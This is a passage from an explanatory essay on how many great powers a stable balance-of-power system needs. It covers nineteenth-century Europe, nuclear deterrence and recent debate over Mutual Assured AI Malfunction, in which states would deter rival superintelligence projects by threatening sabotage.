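|---|---|---|---|
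| 3 | 23 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 37 | 12 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 47 | 15 | 2 |
| 6 | 54 | 17 | 2.3 |

Having five powers instead of three gives the other powers 23 or 24 more years to respond when growth is slow, but only one more year when the leader doubles its strength every year. At that fastest rate, an alliance that takes two years to negotiate and arm would come too late even with five powers.

Conquest must also be slow enough for the other powers to respond before the attacker holds half of the total. Suppose that A has 40 per cent and gains 2 points a month from a victim, while the other powers need three months to move against it. They must start before A reaches 44 per cent. If they need six months, they must start before the attack, because A would otherwise reach 52 per cent before they could move.

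In 1958 Boulding thought that technology was already removing the protection of distance. As destruction became cheaper to carry over long distances, he thought, competition between states had intensified and they had become less able to survive. He suspected that only a world state might still be viable. The number of states has since grown from the roughly one hundred that Kaplan counted in 1961 to nearly two hundred. But most of the new states are small, so their independence is weak evidence of how many major powers the same technology allows.

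## Five great powers in Europe, 1815–1914

Nineteenth-century Europe is the best-known real system with the five great powers that Kaplan required. These powers, known as the pentarchy, were Britain, France, Russia, Austria and Prussia, which in 1871 became the core of a united Germany. All five survived from the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 to the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. They fought no general war in those 99 years, and they fought one another only between 1854 and 1871.

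The number of great powers hardly changed between 1815 and 1914, but their behavior toward one another changed a great deal. The period therefore gives some idea of how much the balance depended on having five powers and how much on parity, restraint and the freedom to choose allies.

### The settlement and the congresses

The victors over Napoleon redrew the map of Europe at the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815, and nearly fell out over it. Russia wanted most of Poland and Prussia wanted all of Saxony. To oppose them, Britain and Austria signed a secret defensive treaty on 3 January 1815 with France, which they had defeated nine months earlier. Russia and Prussia then settled for less. The episode fits Kaplan's rules closely, because a defeated power became a useful ally as soon as the winners quarrelled.

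According to Paul Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, the final settlement met the victors' main needs without despoiling or humiliating France. It also turned central Europe into a defensive zone. The weak states there had repeatedly drawn the stronger powers on either side into war. The congress joined the German states in a confederation led by Austria and Prussia, guaranteed a neutral Switzerland and gave Austria the leading position in Italy.

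After Napoleon's brief return in 1815, the victors imposed on France an indemnity of 700 million francs and an occupation by 150,000 allied troops. France paid early, and at the congress of Aix-la-Chapelle in 1818 the four victors agreed to withdraw their troops and admitted France to their consultations. They also secretly renewed their alliance against France. In 1823 a French army put down a revolution in Spain with the approval of Russia, Austria and Prussia.

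The powers went on meeting to settle disputes, a practice known as the Concert of Europe. After the Belgians revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, a conference in London created an independent Belgium, which the powers jointly guaranteed. In 1840 Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed without France to rescue the Ottoman sultan from his rebellious vassal in Egypt. France prepared for war but backed down when the other four held together, and Austria and Prussia helped it do so honourably.

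Alignments shifted as Kaplan expected. Britain, France and Russia fought together against the Ottoman and Egyptian fleets in 1827. Britain sided with Russia against France in 1840, and with France against Russia in 1854. After 1820 the constitutional governments in the west and the absolutist ones in the east disagreed about how states should be governed, but Schroeder found that the important rivalries were older than this divide and cut across it.

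### The limited wars of 1853–1871

The Crimean War began in 1853 between Russia and the Ottoman Empire. Britain and France joined the Ottomans in 1854, making it the first war between European great powers in 39 years. Schroeder (1986) argued in *The 19th-Century International System* that it should normally have become a general war. It set the two strongest powers against each other, and Britain and France did all they could to draw in Austria, Prussia and other neutrals. Only the Italian kingdom of Sardinia-Piedmont joined them. The British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, wanted to take a great deal of territory from Russia, but he could not win over even his own cabinet. France and Austria persuaded Britain to make peace in 1856, and Europe's borders barely changed.

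The next three wars changed it much more:

- In 1859 France and Sardinia-Piedmont defeated Austria, which lost Lombardy. Most of the other Italian states soon joined Sardinia in a new kingdom of Italy.
- In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks. Austria ceded Venetia to Italy but lost no land to Prussia, which annexed several smaller German states instead.
- In 1870 and 1871 Prussia and its German allies defeated France, took Alsace and part of Lorraine, and demanded five billion francs. The German states united under the Prussian king.

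In all four wars, the powers obeyed Kaplan's rule against eliminating an essential actor. They quickly took losers back into the system and accepted newcomers. Austria allied with Germany in 1879, only 13 years after Prussia defeated it, and Schroeder stressed how readily the other powers accepted Germany and Italy.

The powers did much less to follow the rule of opposing any power that moves toward dominance. Prussia rose from the weakest of the five to the strongest on the continent within a decade, and no coalition tried to stop it or reverse the result. Schroeder thought this was in many ways a fatal error, because it left France facing a militarily superior Germany and deprived Russia of the divided Germany that had protected its western side. According to Campbell and Burns, the powers were passive partly because few people saw at once how German unification would affect the balance.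 Many also regarded unification as a legitimate expression of nationalism that would make Europe more stable.

Campbell and Burns also suggest that victors took so little territory because nationalism had made conquered provinces more trouble than they were worth unless the victor moved the population as well. If that is right, concern for the balance was not the main reason the losers survived, and powers with easier ways to control conquered territory might not have spared them.

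Schroeder objected to the claim that the wars were short because individual statesmen were moderate. Cavour, the Sardinian prime minister, was about to resign in April 1859 because European diplomacy had blocked the war he wanted, and only an Austrian ultimatum brought it about. Bismarck, who became Prussia's leading minister in 1862, needed four years to bring about a war with Austria on the terms he wanted. Schroeder inferred that the system held back aggressive governments even as it decayed.

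### How equal the powers were

The five powers were never equal, and their ranking depends on the measure. The economic historian Paul Bairoch's 1982 estimates of world manufacturing output are a common source for their economic strength. The table shows each power's percentage of the five-power total, calculated from his figures. The German figure for 1830 covers all the German states outside Austria, so Prussia's own share was smaller.

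| Power | 1830 | 1880 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 35 | 45 | 29 |
| France | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| Russia | 21 | 15 | 17 |
| Austria (Austria-Hungary from 1867) | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| German states (Germany from 1871) | 13 | 17 | 31 |

No power held half of the total at any of these dates, but in 1880 Britain came so close that all four of the others had to combine to form a majority without it. At each date every power in the table belonged to at least one minimal winning coalition, which is the condition for survival in Niou and Ordeshook's game models. Even Austria, with 9 per cent in 1913, could have given a majority to Britain and France, or to Germany and Russia.

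Manufacturing output, however, is a poor guide to what an army could do. Britain manufactured more than any other power in 1880 but kept a small army and relied on its navy. Lord Salisbury, a later prime minister, said of Britain's position on the continent, "We are fish". Russia had by far the largest population, with over a third of the five powers' people in 1815 and nearly half in 1914, but it was slow to industrialize. The powers were roughly equal in the nineteenth century partly because the leading ones were strong in different ways, so each was less able to dominate the continent than one would expect from its best statistic.

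Whether Italy was a sixth great power also depends on the measure. The other powers gave it that status soon after its unification in the 1860s, and *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* lists it with Austria-Hungary among states that everyone recognized as great powers despite their industrial weakness. Schroeder considered it still essentially a second-class state. On Bairoch's figures, Italy had about 5 per cent of the six powers' manufacturing in 1880, and no possible coalition would have needed its share to gain a majority. By 1913 a few would have, including an unlikely partnership of Germany and Russia, so Italy had become a marginal great power by this measure.

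### Agreed restraint or a balance of power

Schroeder argued that the settlement of 1815 replaced the eighteenth-century balance of power with something different, whereas most historians have treated it as the restoration of a balance. He compared battlefield deaths in European wars, which killed about 1,858,000 soldiers between 1715 and 1792 and 635,000 between 1815 and 1914. The annual average fell from roughly 24,000 to 6,400, and because Europe's population had nearly doubled, the risk per head fell by a factor of seven or eight.

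The comparison is a problem for the five-actor rule because the same five states were the great powers of the later eighteenth century, so their number cannot explain why the nineteenth was so much more peaceful. The comparison also does not show that the later system was more stable in Kaplan's sense. All five powers survived to 1792, even though, as Schroeder himself noted, eighteenth-century powers regularly tried to partition one another or reduce one another to second rank. The figures also leave out the wars that followed each period, those of 1792–1815 and the First World War, which killed far more people.

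Schroeder traced the change to three arrangements that took shape between 1813 and 1815. First, the treaties and the Concert guaranteed every great power's existence, status and vital interests, and in return each power was to respect treaties and show some restraint. Second, the powers separated European politics from their colonial and maritime quarrels, which had helped to cause most of the major wars of the previous century. At Vienna they discussed only one overseas issue, the slave trade. Third, they left smaller states and confederations between themselves as buffers, where they could compete for influence without annexing territory.

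Schroeder also denied that the powers usually restrained one another by balancing. He argued that they normally used "grouping", in which the other powers held a state to its treaty obligations through conferences and collective pressure. In 1840, four powers defended a common position against France, then helped it to retreat. He thought balancing could not have worked in the most important crises, because Britain and Russia were stronger and far less vulnerable than the other three. He called this a dual hegemony, British in the west and Russian in the east. In his view, the others tolerated it because Britain and Russia seldom used it and allowed them lesser spheres of influence.

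The five-actor rule supposes that a threatened power can find partners for a counter-coalition. If Schroeder is right, Europe's five powers kept the peace for decades without relying on such coalitions, and three of them instead depended mainly on the good behaviour of the two leading powers, Britain and Russia. Later history partly fits this account, since the Concert suffered its worst damage when Britain and Russia went to war with each other in 1854.

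The historian Wolf Gruner disputed this account, which Schroeder had set out in *Did the Vienna Settlement Rest on a Balance of Power?* In his reply, Gruner (1992) described the system as a reformed balance among several powers of different size, with built-in checks, and denied that anyone had designed it as a hegemony of great powers. The secret treaty of January 1815 supports him, since it is an unusually clear case of powers combining against an ally that asked for too much. The diplomats' exchange of lands and populations also supports him. History News Network describes it as compensation, on the theory that a satisfied country would be less likely to challenge the settlement. The German historian Kronenbitter adds that Schroeder's distinction between "equilibrium" and "balance of power" only partly matches how people used those words at the time.

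Schroeder's own evidence is also compatible with a balance. He described the alliance of 1815 as tacitly directed against one of its members, Russia, and wrote that Russia never dominated even central Europe after 1815. Two leading powers that watch each other form a kind of balance, though one with two members rather than five.

Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, treated the Concert as a self-enforcing equilibrium in which each power kept to the settlement because it expected the others to resist any change, and they had reason to do so. This explanation does not depend on a change in the powers' attitudes or on hegemony. In his terms, a threat to resist is credible if carrying it out serves the threatening state's interest and would hurt the challenger enough. The settlement drew the borders so that any large revision would injure several powers strong enough to oppose it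 together. It also gave each power a share roughly matching its military strength, so the strongest had little reason to complain.

Theories of deterrence are hard to test because successful deterrence leaves no war to observe. Slantchev therefore looked for occasions when a state challenged the settlement or when others signalled that they would defend it. He attributed the Concert's end to the loss of credible threats rather than to nationalism and liberalism, the traditional explanations. His argument fits the wars of unification well. In 1866 and 1870 Russia had little wish to save Austria or France, which had both opposed it over the Crimea, and Britain had no army that could have decided a war in Germany.

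Slantchev's condition comes closer than the other accounts to explaining how a balance can sustain itself, and it doesn't specify a number of powers. For every gain that a power might attempt, some state or group must have both the interest and the strength to stop it. This is easier to arrange with five powers than with three, but whether it holds depends on where the borders run and which states are in dispute.

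### How the choice of allies disappeared

Germany and Austria-Hungary allied in 1879, and Italy joined them in 1882. Bismarck also kept Russia tied to Germany through separate agreements, but his successors let the last of these lapse in 1890. Russia and France formed a military alliance that took effect in 1894. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. This left Europe with two groups, the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, and the Triple Entente of Britain, France and Russia.

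Schroeder did not regard these alliances as attempts to dominate Europe. He thought Bismarck built his to stop France from seeking revenge and to keep his partners from fighting one another. The rival alliances of the 1890s blocked each other in Europe and served as bases for competition elsewhere. That competition made it harder to keep colonial quarrels separate from European ones.

The number of coalitions that remained possible is a rough measure of how much freedom the powers lost. If Italy is left out and the five powers are treated as equal, a majority takes three powers, and there are ten ways to form one. The table excludes those that had become unrealistic at each date.

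| Date | Political constraint | Three-power majorities still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1870 | None that lasted | 10 |
| From 1871 | France and Germany will not combine | 7 |
| From 1887 | Austria-Hungary and Russia will not combine either | 4 |
| From 1894 | France stays with Russia, and Germany with Austria-Hungary | 2 |
| From 1907 | Britain stays with France and Russia | 1 |

Because the other four powers formed two hostile pairs, any three-power coalition without Britain would have contained one of those pairs, so every workable majority had to include Britain. Britain could hold this position as long as it had no lasting enemy, even if it was not the strongest power. It lost the position by giving up its freedom to join either side.

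The table simplifies the change. Austria-Hungary and Russia cooperated in the Balkans again around 1900. Britain never formally promised to fight for France or Russia, and its cabinet remained divided until the first days of August 1914. Italy stayed neutral that year and joined the Entente in 1915. Some powers could therefore still choose sides, but the four most heavily committed had almost no freedom to do so.

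As the powers lost alternative partners, each existing ally became more valuable. Germany in 1914 had no other great power to turn to if Austria-Hungary collapsed or deserted it, so its leaders had a strong reason to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even at the risk of a wider war. France had a similar reason to support Russia. All five European powers still existed, and the United States and Japan had also become great powers.

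The First World War destroyed Austria-Hungary, and revolution and defeat left Russia and Germany unable to act as great powers for some years. The system lost an essential actor even though it had at least as many great powers as in 1815, so five powers were not enough to preserve it.

### Tests of the alliance theories

In *The Balance of Power in International History*, Healy and Stein (1973) tested seven balance-of-power propositions by Kaplan and other theorists, including Rosecrance and Singer. They used data on events between the powers from 1870 to 1881, the first part of the system that Bismarck led.

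The propositions did badly. The powers broke the rules of the balance-of-power system, and Healy and Stein found an "ingratiation effect" instead of a mechanism that restored the balance. States courted a powerful rival when balance-of-power theory predicted they would resist it. Alliances also reduced cooperation and attention between allies, contrary to what one would expect.

Healy and Stein did find support for the assumption behind structural balance theory, that relations among three parties tend towards consistency, so that a friend's friend becomes a friend and a friend's enemy an enemy. The mathematician Frank Harary, one of the theorists whose work they tested, had helped to prove that if every set of three relations is consistent in this way, and every pair is either friendly or hostile, the whole group must divide into two hostile camps, unless all its members are friends. The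 tendency that makes alliances coherent can therefore also remove the cross-cutting ties on which a flexible balance depends. Healy and Stein's data end in 1881 and cannot show that this happened by 1907, but the later blocs look much like the two camps the theory predicts.

The test covers only twelve years, when Germany had just won a war and mostly wanted to keep what it had. It may be sensible for a state to court a satisfied power. The findings are still hard to reconcile with the view that Kaplan's rules described how nineteenth-century statesmen behaved.

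Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) got a more favorable result from a test over a longer period. In *Great-power alliance formation, 1871–1914*, they compared the alliances of those 43 years with their game model, which values a coalition by how much it helps its members survive. In the next chapter of the same book, *European conflict resolution, 1875–1914*, they concluded that the alliances were consistent with this calculation. The pattern also fitted the roles their model assigns to Germany as the central power and Britain as the balancer.

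Both tests can be right, because Niou and colleagues examined who allied with whom, while Healy and Stein examined whether states, once in the system, behaved as the theories predicted. States may choose allies to help them survive and still neglect them, or flatter a neighbour they should resist according to the theory.

The longer test also gives little evidence about whether the system was safe. Niou and colleagues expected powers that were safe from elimination to keep threatening one another for smaller gains. The political scientist Partha Chatterjee had argued that flexible alliances can keep a system stable only if the main powers can all grow at the expense of weaker outsiders. Niou and colleagues disagreed because they thought the powers could adjust by shifting resources among themselves. But colonial expansion continued for most of these years, so the European record also makes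 Chatterjee's view somewhat plausible. Alliances that fitted the calculation of survival up to 1914 also led into a war that one of the five powers did not survive.

### Five Italian states, the warlords and three-power systems

Renaissance Italy is the other standard example of a balance of five. The Peace of Lodi in 1454 ended a long war between Milan and Venice, and the two soon joined Florence, the Papal States and Naples in a league. The five fought limited wars over the next forty years. When Venice attacked Ferrara in 1482, the others eventually combined to stop it. All five survived until 1494, when Charles VIII of France invaded, and within a few decades foreign rulers held both Milan and Naples.

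The Italian states could balance one another but not a power from outside. In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Motin counts a group of states as a system only if it does not belong to a larger one. By that standard, Italy's five powers were regional powers in a larger system that included France and Spain and decided their fate. Counting powers is useful only after deciding which outsiders could intervene.

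After President Yuan Shikai died in 1916, rival military leaders divided China. Their factions combined against each leading faction in turn. The Zhili and Fengtian factions defeated the Anhui faction in 1920. Zhili then defeated Fengtian in 1922 and lost to it in 1924, after one of Zhili's own generals changed sides. For some years no faction could dominate. Between 1926 and 1928, the Nationalist party, which aimed to reunite China under one government, defeated or absorbed most of them. Kaplan's fifth rule, that actors should constrain any supporter of an authority above them, covers this danger, but the warlords failed to follow it in time. The warlords are also a poor match for sovereign states, because people in China widely expected the country to be reunited.

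Motin's three-power systems in the ancient eastern Mediterranean and China lasted 79, 50 and 42 years before one of the three powers collapsed or fell to another. He counts nine central wars (intense wars that involve most of the great powers and may threaten their survival) in those 171 years, or one every nineteen years. Europe had none between 1815 and 1914. But eighteenth-century Europe also had five powers and fought such wars, so the Concert of Europe may explain the difference more than the two extra states do.

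His cases are more useful for testing whether adding up states' strength predicts who wins. In third-century China the kingdom of Wei had around 35 million people, against 9.5 million in Wu and 5.5 million in Shu, and about 60 per cent of the three kingdoms' soldiers. It should have been able to defeat the other two together, yet Shu lasted until 264 and Wu until 280. Mountains protected Shu and the Yangzi river protected Wu, while Wei had long borders to guard and suffered decades of unrest at court. In the sixth century Western Wei, later renamed Northern Zhou, started as the weakest of three states, with around 7 million people against 20 million in its eastern rival. Its rulers reformed the army and took territory in the south while the eastern state's leadership decayed, and in 577 they conquered the east.

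## Mutual deterrence in place of many balancing powers

Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 fought without the help of any other great power, and both lost. A state that can by itself do unacceptable harm to any attacker does not need such help. If two states have this ability, neither can safely destroy the other, and the minimum number of powers falls to two.

Deterrence also lowers the strength a power needs to survive. Under Niou and Ordeshook's condition, two powers both survive only if they are exactly equal. Suppose A has 80 per cent of the resources and B has 20. B has nobody to ally with, but if its weapons would survive an attack and could then destroy A's ten largest cities, A's extra resources help only if A can use them to stop those weapons. The physicist Ernest Titterton wrote in 1956 that a country needs enough atomic weapons to defeat an enemy once, however many the enemy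 has.

### Burns on balance and deterrence

Arthur Burns, who later helped Kaplan design his table game, quoted Titterton in an early study of this change, *From Balance to Deterrence* (Burns, 1957). Burns distinguished two effects of a new weapon. It may favour the nations with the most skill or money to produce it. More profoundly, it may lead the major powers to adopt new strategies and so to reassess the value of their resources, alliances and conventional forces.

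Burns modeled the older balance of power with an odd number of equal powers, because powers that can easily form two equal alliances are tempted to do so. He admitted that an odd number of unequal powers could also split this way. But he thought inequality gave a system more chances to correct itself, since powers could then press the two alliances to break up.

In his view, deterrence rested on the fact that a single missile had only a small chance of destroying another missile, but a much larger chance of destroying economic assets worth many times its own cost. An attacker would therefore use up a huge arsenal trying to disarm its victim, and the victim's few surviving missiles could still devastate the attacker.

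Burns at first understated this advantage. He had reasoned that if each missile has a one-in-a-hundred chance of knocking out a launching site, a hundred missiles will destroy it. W. A. O'N. Waugh, of Canberra University College, pointed out that about 37 per cent of the sites would survive, because some would be hit several times and others not at all. In the corrected example, an attacker that fires 50,000 missiles at 500 sites can still expect about 116 hits on its own cities. To cut that number to three, it would have to fire about 230,000 missiles.

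Burns expected few states to become deterrent powers because new electronic equipment was raising what he called the "entrance fee" beyond most nations' resources, although he thought the United States might help some of them pay it. The number of deterrent powers would then depend on the cost of a survivable arsenal, much as Boulding thought the number of states depended on how large a state could be and still be run.

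### Waltz's two self-reliant powers

Waltz argued for two powers on different grounds. When there are only two great powers, he reasoned, each balances the other mainly through its own efforts, such as raising taxes and building up its forces. He thought this more reliable than balancing through allies, because a government can judge its own resources better than another government's promises. Losing an ally also matters less with only two great powers. China broke with the Soviet Union around 1960 and France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966, but neither event changed the balance between the superpowers much. Losing Austria-Hungary in 1914 would have mattered far more to Germany.

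A power can make up for only a moderate gap in income by its own effort. If A has 55 per cent of the two powers' combined income and spends 5 per cent of its own income on its forces, B can match it by spending 6.1 per cent. If A has 80 per cent, B must spend 20 per cent, which few governments could keep up in peacetime. A survivable nuclear force lets B fall much further behind in income before it is in danger.

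In the 1960s Waltz explained the peace between the great powers mainly by their number. He later gave more weight to nuclear weapons, and in 1981 he argued that their gradual spread would make war less likely. This argument does not favour a two-power system, because every state with a secure arsenal could protect itself.

### The unit veto system

In Kaplan's unit veto system, the extreme case of mutual deterrence, even the weakest actor can destroy any other before being destroyed itself. Boulding thought Kaplan was thinking of the smallest nations having hydrogen bombs. The closest real example he could find was the American West in the brief period when almost everyone carried a Colt revolver, nicknamed "the equalizer".

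The revolver in Boulding's comparison lets a weak man kill a strong one, but only if he is still alive to fire it. If actors can destroy each other only by striking first, each has a reason to attack before the others do. The unit veto system can therefore sustain itself only if actors can still strike back after being attacked.

A unit veto system needs only two actors, but a large number is dangerous. If, for illustration, each actor had a 0.2 per cent chance each year of launching an attack through error or recklessness, the chance of at least one such attack over fifty years would be 18 per cent with two actors, 39 per cent with five and 86 per cent with twenty. An extra actor is a possible ally in a balance of power, but in a unit veto system it mostly adds to this risk.

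Mutual deterrence may eventually fail even among a few actors. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider nuclear deterrence statistically almost certain to fail in the long run, and criticize governments for behaving as if it will always work.

### What deterrence needs

To deter an attack, a state must be able to retaliate after a first strike, know who attacked it, convince others that it would carry out its threat, and do more harm than the attacker would accept. Each of these requirements becomes harder to meet as the number of actors grows.

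Surviving a first strike takes more than matching the enemy's weapons. In the late 1950s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence was not automatic. He said people underestimated the difficulty partly because they thought of the arms race as a matter of matching striking forces. For example, a thousand bombers on a few unprotected airfields may invite an attack.

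*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models how deterrence depends on the victim's ability to retaliate after a first strike. In the model, π is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, D is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I is the cost of attacking. The attacker can expect a net gain only if the prize is worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If D is 100 and I is 10, the prize must be worth more than 22 when the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, 120 at 50 per cent, and 1,000 at 10 per cent.

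Several attackers can combine their missiles and divide the retaliation among themselves. Burns concluded that the more deterrent powers there are, the smaller the advantage a group of aggressors needs. In his corrected example, a lone attacker needs 230,000 missiles to reduce the expected retaliation to three hits. By the same formula, four attackers that each accept three hits need roughly 40,000 missiles apiece. Burns had therefore expected that in a world of many deterrent powers, alliances would return, the powers would split into two camps, and the system would eventually return to a balance of power. After Waugh's correction, he thought these tendencies were much weaker and slower, and relevant only if there were scores of deterrent powers.

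Such a joint attack is less tempting than these figures suggest, for two reasons. The victim can threaten to aim all its surviving missiles at one attacker, and no attacker can be sure it would not be the target. The attackers must also divide any spoils, so spreading the retaliation among them helps most when each gets the full benefit of the victim's defeat, for example because it ends a threat to all of them.

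Identifying the attacker is easy when there are only two powers. With five, the victim has four suspects, and retaliating against the wrong one starts another war. Suppose the victim initially considers all four equally likely to have attacked, then finds evidence that is ten times more likely if one of them, B, attacked than if any other suspect did. It can then be 77 per cent sure that B is guilty. With ten powers and nine suspects, the same evidence makes it only 56 per cent sure. The victim would have little doubt about who fired missiles launched from an enemy's territory, but might be less sure who was behind a cyberattack or missiles launched from a submarine.

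Adding a third power, C, to a system of two also makes threats of retaliation less credible. If A retaliates against B, it uses up weapons that it may need against C, so A has a reason to hold back, and B may count on it. But B also uses up weapons by attacking A, and exposes itself to C, so C's presence can discourage the attack as well as the retaliation.

Governments differ in how much harm they will accept when they attack, and a deterrent has to work against the most reckless. The more powers there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a leader who will accept very heavy losses. A state also needs a larger arsenal to be able to punish all the others at once.

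### What deterrence leaves undone

Among states with secure nuclear arsenals, the threat of retaliation can replace allies as a defence against conquest. But an arsenal cannot prevent economic decline, internal revolt or voluntary union with another state, all of which can also reduce the number of powers. The Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons when it broke up in 1991.

Mutual deterrence also does not remove smaller dangers. A government can hardly threaten to destroy an enemy's cities over a border village, because the enemy would destroy its cities in return. NATO therefore kept large conventional forces in Europe during the Cold War. Its members without nuclear weapons also had to rely on an American promise to risk American cities for them, so even with deterrence they still needed a strong ally.

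A new weapon may also end deterrence suddenly. Burns imagined military planners who know that research will produce many new weapons but cannot tell which ones an enemy will adopt. He thought that if they became uncertain enough, they would recommend either an immediate attack or a complete understanding with the enemy. If one of only two powers finds a way to disarm the other, no third power is left to resist it. Among five powers, three others would remain to resist the winner, provided that it could not disarm them too. Extra powers can therefore provide a safeguard if deterrence fails, although they may also make failure more likely.

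### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A weapon that ends deterrence is also the main worry in recent work on AI and the balance of power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define "superintelligence" as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think it might let one state find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or build a nearly perfect missile defence. That state would then have what they call a strategic monopoly, with its rivals at its mercy. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI at the time.

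A state cannot deter such a bid by threatening to retaliate after it succeeds, because the state might have nothing left to retaliate with. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the same conclusion in its model of a race to artificial general intelligence, where the loser has no credible second strike. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that a state threaten to disable a rival's project before it is finished. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

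A state has reason to carry out this threat whether or not its rival can control the new AI. A rival that keeps control may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI may endanger every state, including the one that built it. Hendrycks and colleagues think both outcomes threaten other states' survival, so they expect those states to prefer sabotage to waiting.

They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures. A state would begin with espionage and move to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil training data or quietly damage the training process. It could then openly launch cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply, bomb the datacentre, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. They mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. If this made research ten times faster, a decade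 of progress would take one year.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' situation, because large AI projects are exposed. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach it.

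They want states to maintain this vulnerability deliberately, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in 1972. States would agree to leave their datacentres unfortified, build them far from cities, make clear how their responses would escalate and allow inspections. The standoff is meant to be temporary and to give states time to develop better means of verification.

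MAIM resembles Kaplan's rule of opposing any actor that moves toward dominance, except that one state can enforce it without a coalition. This would be a great advantage if AI progress became too fast for an alliance to form in time, because a state that had already prepared its cyberattacks could act much sooner.

The proposal depends on the assumption that AI can defeat nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could preserve deterrence, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, secure nuclear arsenals would already protect the states that have them from conquest by an AI leader, and sabotaging the leader's datacentres would be an unnecessary risk. States without such arsenals would still have reason to worry.

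### Seeing progress in time

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that rivals cannot observe one another's AI progress well enough for MAIM to work. Intelligence agencies can count chips and datacentres, but they may not be able to see a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost much less than leading American ones. The agencies would also have to watch many companies, each with several sites. Spying may also raise tensions, because information that warns a state of a rival's progress can help it catch up.

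A state might see its rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that they were for a secret superintelligence project. It might also miss a real breakthrough. Either mistake could be disastrous, and each side knows that the other could make them, so each has a reason to strike early.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They think inspections and agreed responses would reduce the dangers, and that states will accept inspections only if rivals can threaten their projects. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the dangers, but it does not show that the standoff would be stable before inspections exist.

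Whether sabotage works also depends on how fast the recursion runs. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Suppose a rival needs two months to notice a recursion and one month to disable it. The rival would have time to stop a recursion that takes a year, but not one that takes three weeks.

### Where to draw the line

In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed seven conditions for successful deterrence. For example, a state must be able to monitor the forbidden step, and its rival must be unable to reach the goal without taking it. He thought MAIM failed mainly because it had no clear line of this kind. AI companies automate their research gradually, so there may be no clear day when recursion begins. A model built to write ordinary software may also turn out to be good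 at AI research.

He also found the proposal circular, because states are supposed to gain inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when the threat applies. He preferred to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in datacentres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but an earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits.

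Wildeford and Delaney raise the same objection in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems to justify a war. They also note that governments regard training an AI model as normal business and an attack on a datacentre as an outrage, attitudes that MAIM would have to reverse.

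Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a rival loses little by leaving the grid alone, while a government that stays well short of an unclear limit on AI research gives up progress that its competitors may still make. Vague limits are therefore likely to be much weaker in AI, unless each side can see that the other is also holding back.

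### Whether sabotage would work

Abecassis doubted that sabotage could do more than slow a project down. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress.

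A delay may be enough, however, if the aim is only to prevent a monopoly. Suppose A is six months ahead of B and sabotage sets A back eight months, putting B ahead. If A then sets B back eight months, A regains its six-month lead, but neither side has come closer to superintelligence. The saboteur must be able to repeat the attack, and each round gives both sides a chance to improve their defences.

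Delay is a weak deterrent if a government believes that coming second means subjugation. The threat then has to include punishment beyond the AI project, which is much more dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target can make threats of its own. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, though they think this might change if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

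Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. MAIM works by disrupting a project, so the victim does not need to know who sabotaged it. They also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival, because the rival must spend money on defences and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This claim is weaker than saying that no state will dare to try, and it gives less reason to expect the balance to last.

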